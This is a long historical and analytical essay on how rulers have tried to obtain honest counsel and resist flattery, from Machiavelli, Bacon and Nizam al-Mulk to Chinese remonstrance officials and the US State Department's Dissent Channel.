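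Most of John's evidence is stories about rulers who tolerated frank speech. When a veteran in legal trouble asked Augustus to appear for him in court, the emperor sent a distinguished lawyer. The veteran shouted that he had not sent a substitute to the battle of Actium, and showed his scars. Augustus blushed and went to court himself. Another man called him a tyrant in the street, and Augustus replied that if he were one, the man would not be saying so. John also quotes a Roman law under which nobody was to suffer for insulting the emperor. The emperor was to ignore a speaker who was merely unprincipled, pity one who was mad, and forgive one who had been wronged. Each case still went to the emperor, who could decide to investigate further.

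Courtiers probably learn more from seeing a rude veteran go unpunished than from any promise, because they can infer that if the king tolerates insults, polite disagreement must be safe. But a ruler may tolerate jokes and still crush serious opposition. John of Salisbury credits even the emperor Domitian with overlooking a joke about his habit of killing flies, but admits that Domitian sometimes raged against his people for no reason. John had supported Henry II before Henry became king of England. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John of Salisbury*, he later opposed Henry's policies towards the English church so openly that the king banished him.

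John warns rulers who prefer flattery more harshly, saying that it is lawful to flatter only a man whom it is lawful to kill. He means a tyrant, who has seized power and bent the laws to his will. A lawful king can therefore expect the truth, and flattery is a way of handling an enemy. If John's readers at court took this seriously, a king who heard constant praise had to wonder whether his courtiers wanted favours or had judged him a tyrant.

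### Machiavelli's few

Niccolò Machiavelli thought John's kind of openness would ruin a prince. In chapter 23 of *The Prince*, he says that courts are full of flatterers because people are so pleased with themselves, and so easily deceived about their own affairs, that they can hardly resist flattery. He argues that a prince's only protection is to let people know that the truth does not offend him, but that if everyone may tell him the truth, they lose respect for him.

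Machiavelli recommends a middle course. The prince chooses a few wise men and lets only them speak the truth to him, and only about what he asks. He must ask them about everything, listen patiently, and then make up his own mind. He should treat them, singly and as a group, so that each knows that speaking more freely will win him more favour. The prince listens to nobody else, and once he has decided, he carries out his decision and sticks to it. Otherwise, flatterers will bring him down, or he will change his mind with every new opinion until nobody respects him.

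The prince should take advice only when he wants it and discourage people from offering it unasked. If he finds that someone has kept the truth from him for any reason, he should show his anger. Because his advisers have licence to speak freely, they aren't punished for honesty, but they risk his anger if they stay silent.

Machiavelli's example of what to avoid is Maximilian I, the Holy Roman Emperor of his day. One of the emperor's agents, a priest called Luca, said that Maximilian consulted nobody and yet never got his way in anything. Machiavelli explains that Maximilian kept his plans secret and asked no one's opinion of them. When he began to carry them out, the people around him found out and objected, and he gave way because he was easily swayed. He undid one day what he had done the day before, so nobody could tell what he wanted or rely on his decisions.

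Maximilian heard the objections he would have heard in council, but too late. An emperor can consider a good objection in an afternoon before his army marches, but after that it may lose him either the campaign or his reputation for meaning what he says. Machiavelli therefore wants a prince to question his advisers at length before deciding and refuse to listen to objections afterward. Refusing to listen is also dangerous, since a prince who has resolved to attack may learn on the road that the enemy has twice as many men as he thought. Machiavelli doesn't say how to tell new facts from old objections.

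He also gives no argument for the claim that general frankness destroys respect. John's stories about Augustus count against it, since the veteran who shouted at the emperor did not visibly harm his authority. But Augustus had already beaten all his rivals, and a prince who took his city last year may be less able to withstand a loss of respect. In *Steering Clear of Sycophants*, published by Genealogies of Modernity, the historian Elizabeth Stice leaves open whether Machiavelli believed the claim, but observes that people often see the truth as a threat to their power and reputation.

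Rewarding free speech can also go wrong. If a prince promotes the boldest speakers fastest, ambitious men will speak boldly just to get ahead, like the "no-men" in Kim and Ryu's model, who defy instructions in order to look well informed. Showing anger at concealment is safer, because a prince can often establish afterwards that a man knew, for example, that a bridge was rotten and said nothing.

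### What the prince forgets to ask

A prince who follows Machiavelli's rule hears from his advisers only about the subjects he raises, so he may miss problems he doesn't suspect. He might question them closely about which pass to defend, for example, and never learn that nobody has paid the garrison.

Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Siar al-Moluk* relates that, by the book's own account, Sultan Malik-Shah asked Nizam al-Mulk, chief minister to the Seljuk sultans of Iran, for a manual of good government in 1086. Scholars still dispute whether the minister wrote all of it. The manual, *Book of Government; or, Rules for Kings*, argues that a king has no excuse for not knowing how his officials behave. His subjects will call him an oppressor if he knows that officials are robbing the peasants and does nothing, and negligent if he doesn't know.

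Nizam al-Mulk advises the king to place informants in every district who answer only to him and draw a regular monthly salary from his treasury. According to the commentary in Milestone Documents' *Book of Government; or, Rules for Kings*, the salary was unusual because most officials lived on unreliable income from land grants, rents and plunder, and unpaid men were easy to bribe. Nizam al-Mulk also recommends sending spies to the borders disguised as merchants, pedlars, beggars and Sufi mystics.

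Independent informants let the king compare a governor's report with one from someone the governor cannot promote or dismiss. If a dozen officials predict a good harvest because the governor did, one informant who has walked through the fields can expose them.

A king's informant depends on him as much as a governor's staff depend on the governor. If the informant learns that the king suspects a general, he has the same reason as a yes-man to find evidence of treason. Nizam al-Mulk calls the work delicate and says it needs men who are above suspicion and have no interests of their own. But a king who knew how to find such men would already have less trouble with flatterers. Informants are also better at reporting what governors do than at telling the king that his own plan is foolish.

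### A place for flattery

Most of these writers wanted flattery out of the palace, but Nizam al-Mulk gave it a place there and tried to keep it away from government business. He thinks a king needs "boon-companions", men he can drink, hunt and talk nonsense with. A companion should be cheerful, tell good stories and play chess and backgammon. He must always agree with the king, greet whatever he says with "Bravo!", and never tell him what to do, but he may not hold public office. The king can consult him about feasts and polo, but on war, punishment, taxes or the peasantry he should ask his ministers, the nobles and experienced elders.

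The arrangement lets the king indulge his appetite for praise where it can do less harm. The companion is open about his role, and since he can't hold office, he can't use the king's favour to oppress a province. He may also be useful. In *On the Courtiers and Familars of Kings*, Reuben Levy's 1929 translation of the same chapter, companions bring the king information about his vassals "like spies". The chapter also describes kings who shunned doctors and astrologers because the doctor kept them from food they enjoyed and the astrologer forbade everything worth doing.

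Nizam al-Mulk's separation of the king's companions from his advisers probably would not hold. A man who praises the king day and night affects how the king sees himself, and the king takes that view into the council chamber. Nizam al-Mulk also wants officials always to fear the king, so that they don't abuse his favour. The men the king consults about war are therefore frightened of him, and the companions who are at ease with him have to agree with him.

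### How to run a council

In *Of Counsel*, from his 1625 essay collection, Francis Bacon explains how a king should question frightened or self-interested people. He lists three dangers in taking advice: secrets may leak, the king may look weak, and counsellors may advise for their own good instead of his.

On secrecy, Bacon replies that a king need not tell every counsellor everything, and can ask what he should do without announcing what he will do. Some French kings had relied instead on a small inner cabinet. Bacon calls this a remedy worse than the disease, because one man who loves to tell secrets does more harm than many who know their duty to keep them. He allows an exception for a prudent king with trustworthy confidants, such as Henry VII, who shared his important business only with Morton and Fox.

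Bacon uses a myth to answer the worry that taking advice makes a king look weak. Jupiter married Metis, whose name means counsel. When she became pregnant he swallowed her, and Pallas Athena was later born, fully armed, from his head. Bacon says kings should likewise let their council develop a plan, then take it back and announce it as their own. This advice would suit Machiavelli's prince, but a counsellor who never gets credit for a good plan has less reason to work on one.

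Most of Bacon's practical rules deal with bad faith. He advises kings to hear their counsellors both separately and together, because people speak more freely in private and more respectfully in front of others. He would have them hear lesser men mostly in private, so that they are not overawed, and great men mostly in company, so that they stay respectful.

Questioning counsellors separately can make a king more likely to reach the right answer. Suppose three counsellors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If the king asks each one alone and follows the majority, he will be right 78% of the time. If he asks them together and the two juniors repeat what the senior man says, he will be right only 70% of the time, even though the council is unanimous. Thomas Hobbes later agreed that a ruler is better off hearing his advisers separately.

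Bacon wants the king to hold a meeting as well as private interviews, because a man alone with the king may indulge his own whims, while in company he has to consider other people's. The essay gives no order, but the private interviews should presumably come first, before the juniors have heard what the senior man thinks.

Bacon advises a king presiding over his counsellors not to show which way he leans, or they will "sing him a song of placebo" ("placebo" is Latin for "I shall please"). The same remedy follows from the yes-man model. Bacon also says that a good counsellor understands his master's business better than his master's character, since a man who has studied the king's character will feed his moods. But a king who has ruled for ten years has shown his preferences in hundreds of decisions, and an attentive counsellor can guess the next one. The king also has to say what he wants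 to achieve, or nobody can advise him, so he can usually hide at most which of the available plans he prefers.

Bacon writes that at a long table the few men at the upper end decide everything, while a square table or seats around the walls bring in the opinions of counsellors who sit lower. He recommends proposing an important matter on one day and discussing it on the next. He prefers committees of neutral members to committees with equal numbers of partisans from each side. He also expects counsellors to watch one another, so that the king hears of any plot. That works only while they are rivals. If they have all bought land that a new canal will make valuable, none of them will tell the king.

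Bacon's last suggestion is that kings read, because "books will speak plain, when counsellors blanch". He especially recommends books by people who have held power themselves. A dead author wants nothing from the king and has no reason to fear him. But the author also knows nothing of the king's present difficulty. The king chooses what to read and decides whether it applies to him, so he may read about a tyrant ruined by flattery and think the warning is about someone else.

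### Punishing flatterers and educating princes

Two of these authors also wanted to frighten flatterers. John of Salisbury quotes a speech in which Caelius Balbus, whom scholars have not identified, urges Augustus to torture those who applaud him as a god. John also cites a church rule that rejects clergymen known for flattery, and asks whether all the faithful should expel flatterers too.

The Dutch scholar Erasmus took up the idea in *The Education of a Christian Prince*, which he wrote for the future emperor Charles V. Genealogies of Modernity reports his claim that flatterers had played leading parts in every state that suffered a great tyranny. He compared flattery to tampering with the prince's coinage, which carried severe penalties. He regarded the prince as the most precious thing the country had and considered the death penalty for those who corrupted him, at a time when courts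 executed people for theft.

Punishment should deter flattery, but someone has to decide who is a flatterer. Suppose 5 of a king's 20 courtiers flatter him, and he has a fairly good test that catches four in five flatterers but also condemns one in five honest men. He will punish four flatterers and three honest men. The remaining courtiers will conclude that agreeing with the king is dangerous, and will make a point of disagreeing with him about something harmless. A king who is already under the flatterers' influence will do worse, because they will help him choose whom to punish. John feared that the flatterers of his day were strong enough to drive out the honest men in an open struggle.

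Erasmus's other remedy was to educate the prince before he had any power. He reasoned that people who cannot choose a hereditary prince should choose his tutor with great care. A child who learns to love the truth early may find flattery distasteful later, and his teacher can correct him in ways that no minister can correct a king. But the teacher knows the boy will rule and may flatter him, as Carneades said such teachers do. Even an able tutor may fail, as Seneca did with Nero.

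Erasmus translated Plutarch's essay on flatterers and friends into Latin and dedicated it to Henry VIII of England, which gave a reigning king Plutarch's tests for telling the two apart. The gift did not stop Henry from later having Erasmus's friend Thomas More executed.

### Does a prince have to be wise already?

Machiavelli ends his chapter with what he calls a rule that never fails, that a prince who is not wise himself cannot be well advised. He admits one exception, a prince who by luck hands everything over to a single, very prudent man. That prince would be well governed, but not for long, because the man would soon take his state from him.

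*The Prince* argues that an unwise prince with several advisers would get conflicting advice and could not reconcile it. Each adviser would think of his own interests, and the prince could neither control them nor see through them. He could not find better advisers, because men turn out false unless something forces them to be honest. The book therefore concludes that good advice, whoever gives it, comes from the prince's wisdom rather than the other way around.

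A ruler needs wisdom to choose honest advisers, but one wise enough to do so seems to need them least, and the fool who needs them most will choose badly. This is awkward for anyone who writes a book of advice.

Part of the difficulty disappears once we separate the kinds of wisdom involved. A prince may be an excellent judge of men and know nothing about ships, coinage or the politics of a foreign court, which is why Bacon's king hears from seamen, lawyers and officers of the mint. It is wrong to say that a shrewd prince needs such people least, because he can tell which of them to trust and so gains more from them than a fool does. This helps his own subjects, but not people who live under a fool.

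Checking advice is also often easier than producing it. If a minister claims that the granary holds half of what the steward reported, the king can have someone open the doors, even if he has no talent for accounts. But he cannot check in the same way whether a neighbour will attack next spring.

For some questions of that kind, the king can record how often each adviser is right, which extends Isocrates's suggestion that a king should judge men by what they say about particular cases. In the earlier example, an honest adviser was right 80% of the time and a flatterer who echoed the king was right 60% of the time. If the king writes down each man's advice on ten questions and later learns all the answers, the honest man will have the better record about 78% of the time, the two will tie 12% of the time, and the flatterer will have the better record 10% of the time. With twenty questions,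 the honest man will have the better record about 90% of the time.

The king must be able to count and willing to look at the result, but he doesn't need good judgement about any of the ten questions. He must eventually learn the answers, and the honest man must not start echoing him too, which is another reason for the king to follow Bacon and hide his opinion. Both men must also answer the same questions, or the one with the easier questions may look better.

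Machiavelli's exception is also doubtful. Nizam al-Mulk held enormous power under two sultans for nearly thirty years and did not take the throne. Encyclopaedia Iranica records that he lost his office early in 1092 and was murdered later that year. Malik-Shah may have been abler than the prince Machiavelli had in mind. The vizier model described earlier partly supports Machiavelli, since an able minister can better judge when a plot would succeed.

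Finally, some rulers recognise an honest man and avoid him because he is honest. Isocrates thought most people treat those who admonish them this way. Such a king lacks the will to listen, though he may be more willing on some days than on others. When he is calm, he can name his critics and promise to hear them before he signs any death sentence. Whether he keeps that promise when he is next enraged depends on whether anyone can hold him to it, which is one argument for giving critics a permanent office.

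A ruler has to adopt these remedies himself, so they help only if he has a little self-doubt, or at least some curiosity about whether his advisers were right.

| Remedy | Mechanism | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| License people of good judgement to criticise (Isocrates) | Makes honesty safer for those worth hearing | The king has to identify them and can withdraw the licence |
| Tolerate criticism from anyone (John of Salisbury) | Shows everyone that disagreement is safe | May cost a weak ruler respect; a tyrant can tolerate jokes too |
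| Question a few wise men and punish concealment (Machiavelli) | Brings out objections before the decision and makes silence risky | The prince may not know what to ask; rewards for boldness attract poseurs |
| Pay independent informants (Nizam al-Mulk) | Gives the king a check on his officials' reports | Informants may report what the king already suspects |
| Keep agreeable companions out of office (Nizam al-Mulk) | Separates pleasant company from decisions | Constant praise still affects how the king sees himself |
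| Ask advisers separately and hide your own preference (Bacon) | Stops them copying the king or each other | Experienced courtiers can guess what he prefers |
| Read books by people who held power (Bacon) | Dead authors want nothing from the king | He decides which lessons apply to him |
| Punish flatterers (John of Salisbury, Erasmus) | Makes flattery more expensive | A misled king punishes honest men; others learn to fake dissent |
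| Educate the prince early (Erasmus) | Forms his character before he has favours to give | His teachers know that he will be king |

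## Can an office or a rule make dissent safe?

A king who promises to hear his critics can break that promise when he is angry. Chinese governments tried for some two thousand years to address this problem by making criticism somebody's job. Formal criticism of a ruler by a subject or official is called *jian* in Chinese, usually translated as remonstrance. Because it was a duty to the emperor, an official who told him he was wrong could claim to be obeying him.

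### A duty to object

The best-known statement of the duty comes in chapter 15 of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a short dialogue that Chinese schoolboys memorised for centuries. Zengzi, a disciple of Confucius, asks whether a son is filial if he does whatever his father tells him. Confucius is appalled, and says that in ancient times an emperor with seven ministers willing to argue with him kept his empire even if he had lost the Way himself. A feudal lord needed five such ministers, a great officer three, and a father one such son. Confucius concludes that a son or minister must oppose a father or ruler who is about to do wrong.

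Isocrates had similarly argued that critics protect a ruler from ruin. The Chinese text also treats a minister's silence as a failure toward his lord, whereas in a Greek courtier it was merely prudent. The *Record of Rites*, another Confucian classic, limits the duty to remonstrate. After three failed attempts, a minister should leave, but a son, who cannot leave his father, should follow him in tears.

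Chinese emperors created posts for officials to criticise them. The Tang dynasty (618–907) had remonstrance officials of several grades, including junior ones with titles such as "reminder", whose task was to point out what the emperor had overlooked. A separate body, the Censorate, investigated and impeached other officials. The division was never strict, and by the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) the censors and the secretaries who checked the ministries' paperwork criticised both emperors and officials.

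The law gave these men little protection. Under the Tang code, the penalty for abusing the emperor with real malice was beheading. If a man had been discussing mistakes in government and his criticism involved the emperor, the judges referred the case to the emperor himself. The critic's safety depended on the man he had criticised, as it did under the Roman law that John of Salisbury admired.

Custom protected critics rather better. For long periods censors could bring charges based on rumour, without naming an informant. According to a later story, the founder of the Song dynasty carved an oath in stone forbidding his heirs to execute scholars or anyone who sent the throne a written address, called a memorial. Historians doubt that the stone existed, but Song emperors did usually exile their critics and seldom killed them. Emperors also grew up on the story of the last Shang king, who supposedly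 cut out the heart of his uncle Bi Gan for remonstrating with him, and they knew that historians would compare them to that king if they killed a critic.

This restrained only emperors who cared about the comparison. In 1524 the Jiajing emperor of the Ming wanted to give his dead father, who had never reigned, the honours of an emperor. More than two hundred officials knelt in protest at a palace gate. The emperor had many of them arrested and beaten, and more than a dozen died.

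### Wei Zheng and the emperor who wanted critics

Wei Zheng (580–643), the model of successful remonstrance, first served the Tang crown prince and urged him to act against his ambitious younger brother. In 626 the younger brother struck first. He killed the crown prince, pushed their father into abdicating, and took the throne as Emperor Taizong. When Taizong asked Wei why he had stirred up trouble between the brothers, Wei answered that the crown prince would still be alive if he had taken Wei's advice. Taizong made him a remonstrance official.

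Taizong also required remonstrance officials to attend when his chief ministers came to discuss policy, so that these officials heard of a plan before he had committed himself to it. Some officials could also hold up an edict by refusing to sign it. When Taizong wanted to conscript youths below the usual age, Wei refused several times to sign the edict. Taizong sent for him in a rage. Wei said that a man who drains a pond will catch plenty of fish and have none next year, and added that the emperor had already broken several promises to his people. Taizong dropped the plan and gave Wei a golden jar.

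Wei knew his safety depended on Taizong. He once asked the emperor to let him be a good minister rather than a loyal one. Good ministers, he explained, win fame for themselves and glory for their ruler, while loyal ministers like Bi Gan die with their families and their ruler is remembered as a tyrant.

Most of these scenes come from the *Zhenguan zhengyao* ("Essentials of Government of the Zhenguan Reign"), which the court historian Wu Jing compiled from official records more than half a century after Taizong died. Wu Jing wrote it for a reigning emperor, though scholars disagree about which one. He wanted that emperor to behave like Taizong, so he had good reason to choose conversations in which listening to advice turned out well. Taizong had also influenced the record. Court historians were supposed to keep their notes from the emperor, but he pressed to see what they had written about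 him, and his chief minister gave him an edited version. Taizong had killed two brothers to become emperor and badly needed a reputation for virtue, which his gracious replies to Wei Zheng helped to supply.

Even in this friendly record, Taizong's tolerance wore out. About twelve years into the reign, Wei told him that he had once encouraged people to criticise him, had later accepted it gladly, and now put up with it with obvious resentment. When Wei died in 643, Taizong wrote the inscription for his monument. Then two men Wei had recommended were suspected of treason, and Taizong heard that Wei had shown copies of his remonstrances to a historian. He cancelled his daughter's engagement to Wei's son and had the monument pulled down. After his invasion of Korea failed in 645, he said that Wei would have stopped him from going, and had the monument put back up. According to Seneca, Augustus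 had said much the same of Agrippa and Maecenas, though Wei had at least left a record of opposing his emperor.

### Hai Rui buys a coffin

Hai Rui had no such emperor, and remonstrance was not his job. He was a mid-level official in the Ministry of Revenue when he sent a memorial to the Jiajing emperor in the winter of 1565–66 (accounts differ on the month). By then the emperor had stayed away from court audiences for more than twenty years and devoted himself to Daoist rites and elixirs of long life. Hai Rui told him that he had neglected his government, his sons and his wife, and that people punned on his reign name to say that every house was bare. He also wrote that the empire had long thought the emperor was in the wrong.

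According to the official history of the Ming, the emperor threw the memorial on the floor and shouted to his men to seize Hai Rui before he could escape. A eunuch told him that Hai Rui had already bought his coffin and said goodbye to his wife, and would not run. The emperor reread the memorial over the following months. He said that Hai Rui might be a Bi Gan, but that he himself was not the last Shang king. Eventually, ill and angry, he had Hai Rui imprisoned and interrogated. The Ministry of Justice recommended death. The emperor neither approved nor rejected the sentence, and when a junior official asked him to release Hai Rui, he had the official beaten a hundred strokes and imprisoned as well. Hai Rui went free only because the emperor died in January 1567.

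Bi Gan's story seems to have saved Hai Rui's life, since the emperor could not kill him without casting himself as the tyrant. It did nothing for the junior official, who was not famous, and there is no sign that the emperor changed his habits. Hai Rui later governed the rich region around Suzhou, where he forced great landowners to give back land. People he had annoyed sought his removal, and his fellow officials impeached him through the institution that was meant to protect critics of the throne. He spent some fifteen years out of office.

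In 1959 Mao Zedong urged party members to imitate Hai Rui's courage. A few months later the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a letter criticising his economic policy, and Mao dismissed him. The historian Wu Han, who had responded to Mao's appeal, wrote a play about Hai Rui's dismissal. In 1965 Mao's allies attacked the play as a coded defence of Peng, and their attack helped start the Cultural Revolution. Wu Han died in prison in 1969.

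### The licensed fool

European courts are supposed to have had a humbler official critic, the fool. In Shakespeare's *Twelfth Night*, Olivia says that an "allowed fool" cannot slander anyone, however much he rails. Erasmus, in *The Praise of Folly*, claims that kings enjoy hearing fools tell truths that would get a wise man killed. The idea is plausible, since a fool belongs to no party and cannot hope to become a minister, and a king can laugh at what he says without answering it.

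Household accounts show that kings fed and clothed fools, but they show much less about what fools said. The records of Henry VIII's fool, Will Somer, mainly concern his clothes and, after Henry's death, the appointment of a man to look after him. This suggests that he may have been what contemporaries called a "natural" fool, a person with an intellectual disability. Most of his famous jokes come from books and plays that appeared decades after he died. The fool in *King Lear*, who persistently tells his master the truth, is Shakespeare's invention, and even Lear threatens him with the whip.

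Chinese jesters appear in similar legends. The historian Sima Qian tells of a jester who served the second emperor of Qin. When the emperor decided to lacquer the walls of his capital, the jester called it a splendid idea because no enemy could climb walls that slippery. The only difficulty, he said, would be finding a drying room big enough for them. The emperor laughed and gave up the plan. The joke was good advice, but Sima Qian wrote about a century later, so the exchange may not have happened as he tells it.

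Archibald Armstrong, fool to James I and then to Charles I of England, is one of the better documented cases of the limits on a fool's licence to mock. In 1638, when Archbishop Laud's new prayer book had provoked riots in Scotland, Armstrong mocked Laud about it. Laud complained, and the king's council ordered that Armstrong have his fool's coat pulled over his head and leave the court. Armstrong was right about the prayer book, which led to war. But his licence covered only jokes that powerful people were willing to find funny, and rulers don't revise a policy because a fool has mocked it.

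### The Dissent Channel

The US State Department has tried to protect critics with a written rule. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy can send a confidential message to the department's leaders through its Dissent Channel. The idea grew out of the Vietnam War. In 1970 a group of diplomats signed a letter to the Secretary of State opposing American action in Cambodia. President Nixon wanted to "fire the sons of bitches", according to *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service*, by the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union. The department resisted, and the signers kept their jobs.

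*The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, describes the channel's early history. In February 1971 the department declared that officers could dissent "without fear of pressure or penalty". That April, staff at the consulate in Dhaka tested this promise by sending a cable that asked Washington to intervene against the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. Policy did not change, and Archer Blood, the consul who had let them send it, soon lost his post. The first instructions for dissenters did not require anyone to act on their messages. After younger officers objected, in April 1972 the department made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for distributing and answering the messages.

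The rule requires senior officials to reply, within 30 to 60 days according to The American Conservative's *Blinken's Breach of Faith*, and forbids them to retaliate. A 1998 edition of the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* made anyone who punished a dissenter or revealed his name without authority subject to disciplinary action. This is more protection than Wei Zheng had, because an official who takes revenge commits an offence. But the department enforces the rule on itself, and its leaders serve the president whose policy the dissenter is attacking.

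Diplomats seldom use the State Department's Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files from 1972 to 2017, an average of almost nine a year. The most in one year was 33, in 1977, the first year of a new administration. They regard the low figure as healthy, because most disagreement should happen in ordinary memos and meetings, with the channel reserved for cases where those have failed. But some diplomats avoid it because they think using it would hurt their careers, so the low count could reflect either cause.

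Others have suspected the channel's purpose from the start. In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, Kai Bird recalls a 1971 newspaper report that the department wanted to stop its staff from leaking to the press. He thought the channel was dying thirteen years after its creation. According to a 2011 article in *The Foreign Service Journal*, the Nixon administration oversold the channel to the public as a way for ordinary diplomats to influence policy. Berndt and Holzer reply that messages have led to policy reviews and shifted timetables, and have sometimes changed how leaders thought about a problem years later. Outsiders can't check this because most of the files are still classified.

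Confidentiality protects a dissenter from exposure, but it also protects his superiors from scrutiny. In July 2021 diplomats in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government might fall. When a congressional committee later demanded the cable, Secretary of State Antony Blinken eventually let members see it. The American Conservative called this a betrayal, arguing that diplomats would write less freely if they expected outsiders to read their messages. Without the disclosure, though, Congress could not have judged what the department had done with the warning.

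In 2025, ten officers sent a dissent message against the dismantling of USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency. The American Foreign Service Association later gave them an award for it. One of them, Andrea Capellán, told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the cable existed. A dissenter cannot disprove such a denial without breaking the secrecy that protects her. Another of the ten, Eric Burkett, was proud of having objected, "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been". The journal credits the message with prompting questions in Congress, but the administration still dismantled the agency.

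In May 2026, the State Department's rules on public statements still mentioned the channel, and the department's careers page told applicants about an internal route for dissent. But new staff no longer hear about the channel in their orientation training, according to a New York Times report relayed in AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*.

Supervisors now have to rate diplomats on "fidelity" to the administration's policies. In AFSA's *At the Breaking Point* (2025), a survey with more than 2,100 replies, 77% called the rating a major or moderate concern. A rule against reprisal is hard to apply to a low fidelity rating, because the supervisor can always say he had another reason for it.

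A second AFSA survey, in the summer of 2026, found that diplomats were under pressure to make their reports agree with the administration's views, as CBS News reported in *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026). Only 1,061 of 6,400 members answered, and unhappy members may well have been more likely to reply. A department spokeswoman dismissed the respondents as "disgruntled employees who apparently have a lot of time on their hands", which is unlikely to have encouraged others to respond. In a late-2025 survey of federal staff, which had about 11,000 replies, only 22.5% were confident that they could report suspected wrongdoing without retaliation, according to Military Times' *DOD civilian satisfaction scores drop sharply in independent 2025 survey* (2026). Reporting wrongdoing differs from disputing a policy, but employees who are afraid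 to report wrongdoing are unlikely to risk open disagreement.

### Critics by appointment

Another way to protect a critic is to order him to criticise, because nobody can blame him for disloyalty if he is following instructions. For centuries, when the Catholic Church considered making someone a saint, an official popularly called the devil's advocate had to argue against the candidate, whatever he privately thought. John Paul II greatly reduced the role in 1983 and then canonised far more people than his recent predecessors, though he also wanted more saints and relaxed other requirements.

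Armies and intelligence services use red teams, groups that attack their own side's plans as an enemy would. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game held in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy force and sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, arguing that thousands of troops still had exercises to complete. Van Riper gave up his command in protest. The organisers had a fair point about training, but their decision meant that the red team could win only when its employer allowed it.

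A government can also turn a sincere critic into an appointed one. George Ball, the number two at the State Department in the mid-1960s, opposed escalation in Vietnam. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1968 that his colleagues encouraged Ball to act as the house devil's advocate and asked him to speak his piece from time to time. This let Ball feel that he had done his duty and the others feel that they had heard the other side, but the escalation continued.

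### What the experiments found

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by the psychologists Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with three versions of an appointed devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better thinking than any of the three. Nemeth's group also found signs that people who faced a devil's advocate put their effort into reinforcing what they already believed, though they could tell themselves that they had considered the objections.

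Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, while others had a member who preferred a different option. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then watched what information the groups asked for. Groups tend to ask for information that supports the choice they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

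The technique looks better in other experiments because they compare it with having no critic at all. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the laboratory studies up to then found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate's critique than with an expert's recommendation alone. In a 1986 experiment with 120 business students, David Schweiger and two colleagues found that groups with a built-in critic made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to go on working together. A ruler who appoints a critic may notice the unpleasantness immediately but the better decisions only much later, if at all.

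These experiments suggest that an appointed critic is better than none but worse than a sincere one. But none of them gave anyone the power to ruin the dissenter. In the laboratory, the sincere critic always speaks because the experimenter has arranged it. At court, he may see what happened to the last dissenter and keep quiet, leaving the appointed critic as the only one the king hears.

In the earlier example, the king's honest adviser was right in 32 of his 44 objections, so the king learned something from the mere fact that he objected. A devil's advocate who must attack every plan objects 100 times and is right 40 times, because 40 of the king's 100 hunches were wrong. The king therefore learns nothing from the objection alone. He has to judge the arguments, and if he could do that reliably, he would need less help.

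Now suppose objecting is dangerous, and the honest adviser speaks only when he is nearly certain. He might object 10 times and be right 9 times. The king should take these objections very seriously, but he never hears about 23 other mistakes the adviser noticed.

A king could try to make dissent both safe and informative by requiring his critic to report on every plan but allowing him to report that he has found nothing seriously wrong. An objection would then be informative because the critic would not have to object to every plan. But the critic would be choosing when to object, and the king could hold that choice against him.

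## Does loyal advice extend to a ruler's aims and character?

A critic who must report on every plan still has to know what counts as a fault. Suppose a king badly wants to conquer a small kingdom beyond the mountains that has done him no harm, and he asks three advisers what they think.

A king's general says his plan to invade a neighbouring country will fail, because the neighbour can hold both passes with 5,000 men and snow will close them in October. The treasurer thinks the king will win and regret it. Garrisons will cost 90 chests of silver a year, taxes from the conquered country will bring in 60, and two larger neighbours will take fright and form an alliance. The king's old tutor says he should not want the country at all. He says that thousands of people who never wronged the king will die, and that the king wants the war mainly because his father won a bigger one.

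The general, the treasurer and the tutor are all being frank, and any of them might lose his post for it. But the king can satisfy the general by marching in June with mountain troops, and the treasurer by taxing the conquered more heavily. Neither change would meet the tutor's objection, and the other two men's honest advice will have helped the conquest succeed and left the conquered people poorer. The king can tell which sort of objection he is hearing by asking each man whether he would still object to a war that was certain to succeed and make a profit.

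Much of the frankness that ancient writers praised was practical advice, the kind a general or treasurer gives. Demaratus told Xerxes how his invasion would fail, and Isocrates defended candid advisers because they keep a king from ruin. Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, went further when Croesus, the rich king of Lydia, asked him about happiness. Plutarch recalls that Solon named an obscure Athenian, Tellus, and two brothers, Biton and Cleobis, as happier than the king. Solon was telling the king that his view of what makes a life good was wrong, rather than helping him with a plan.

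### Why a friend might question the aim

Plutarch counts criticism of a ruler's aims and character as loyalty because he thinks a friend advises the reasoning part of a man's soul. If a king wants his neighbour's land out of envy of his dead father, a courtier who helps him get it indulges his envy and harms him, while a tutor who argues against the war is acting as his friend.

If argument fails, Plutarch's friend refuses to take part. Plutarch rejects the orator Gorgias's view that a friend asks only for honest help but will do dishonest things in return. He says a friend may share in advice, testimony and misfortune, but not in plots, fraud or crime. He admires the Spartans who, after Antipater defeated them, asked him to impose any burden he liked as long as it was not dishonourable. A general who agreed with the tutor might likewise volunteer for the most dangerous post on the frontier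 but decline to lead the invasion. The king could send somebody else, but he would know that the general was willing to lose his career over the objection.

The argument's weak point is its division of the soul into better and worse parts, because an adviser can attribute any wish he dislikes to the worse part. A king who replies that he has thought about the war calmly for ten years cannot prove that his wish for it comes from reason.

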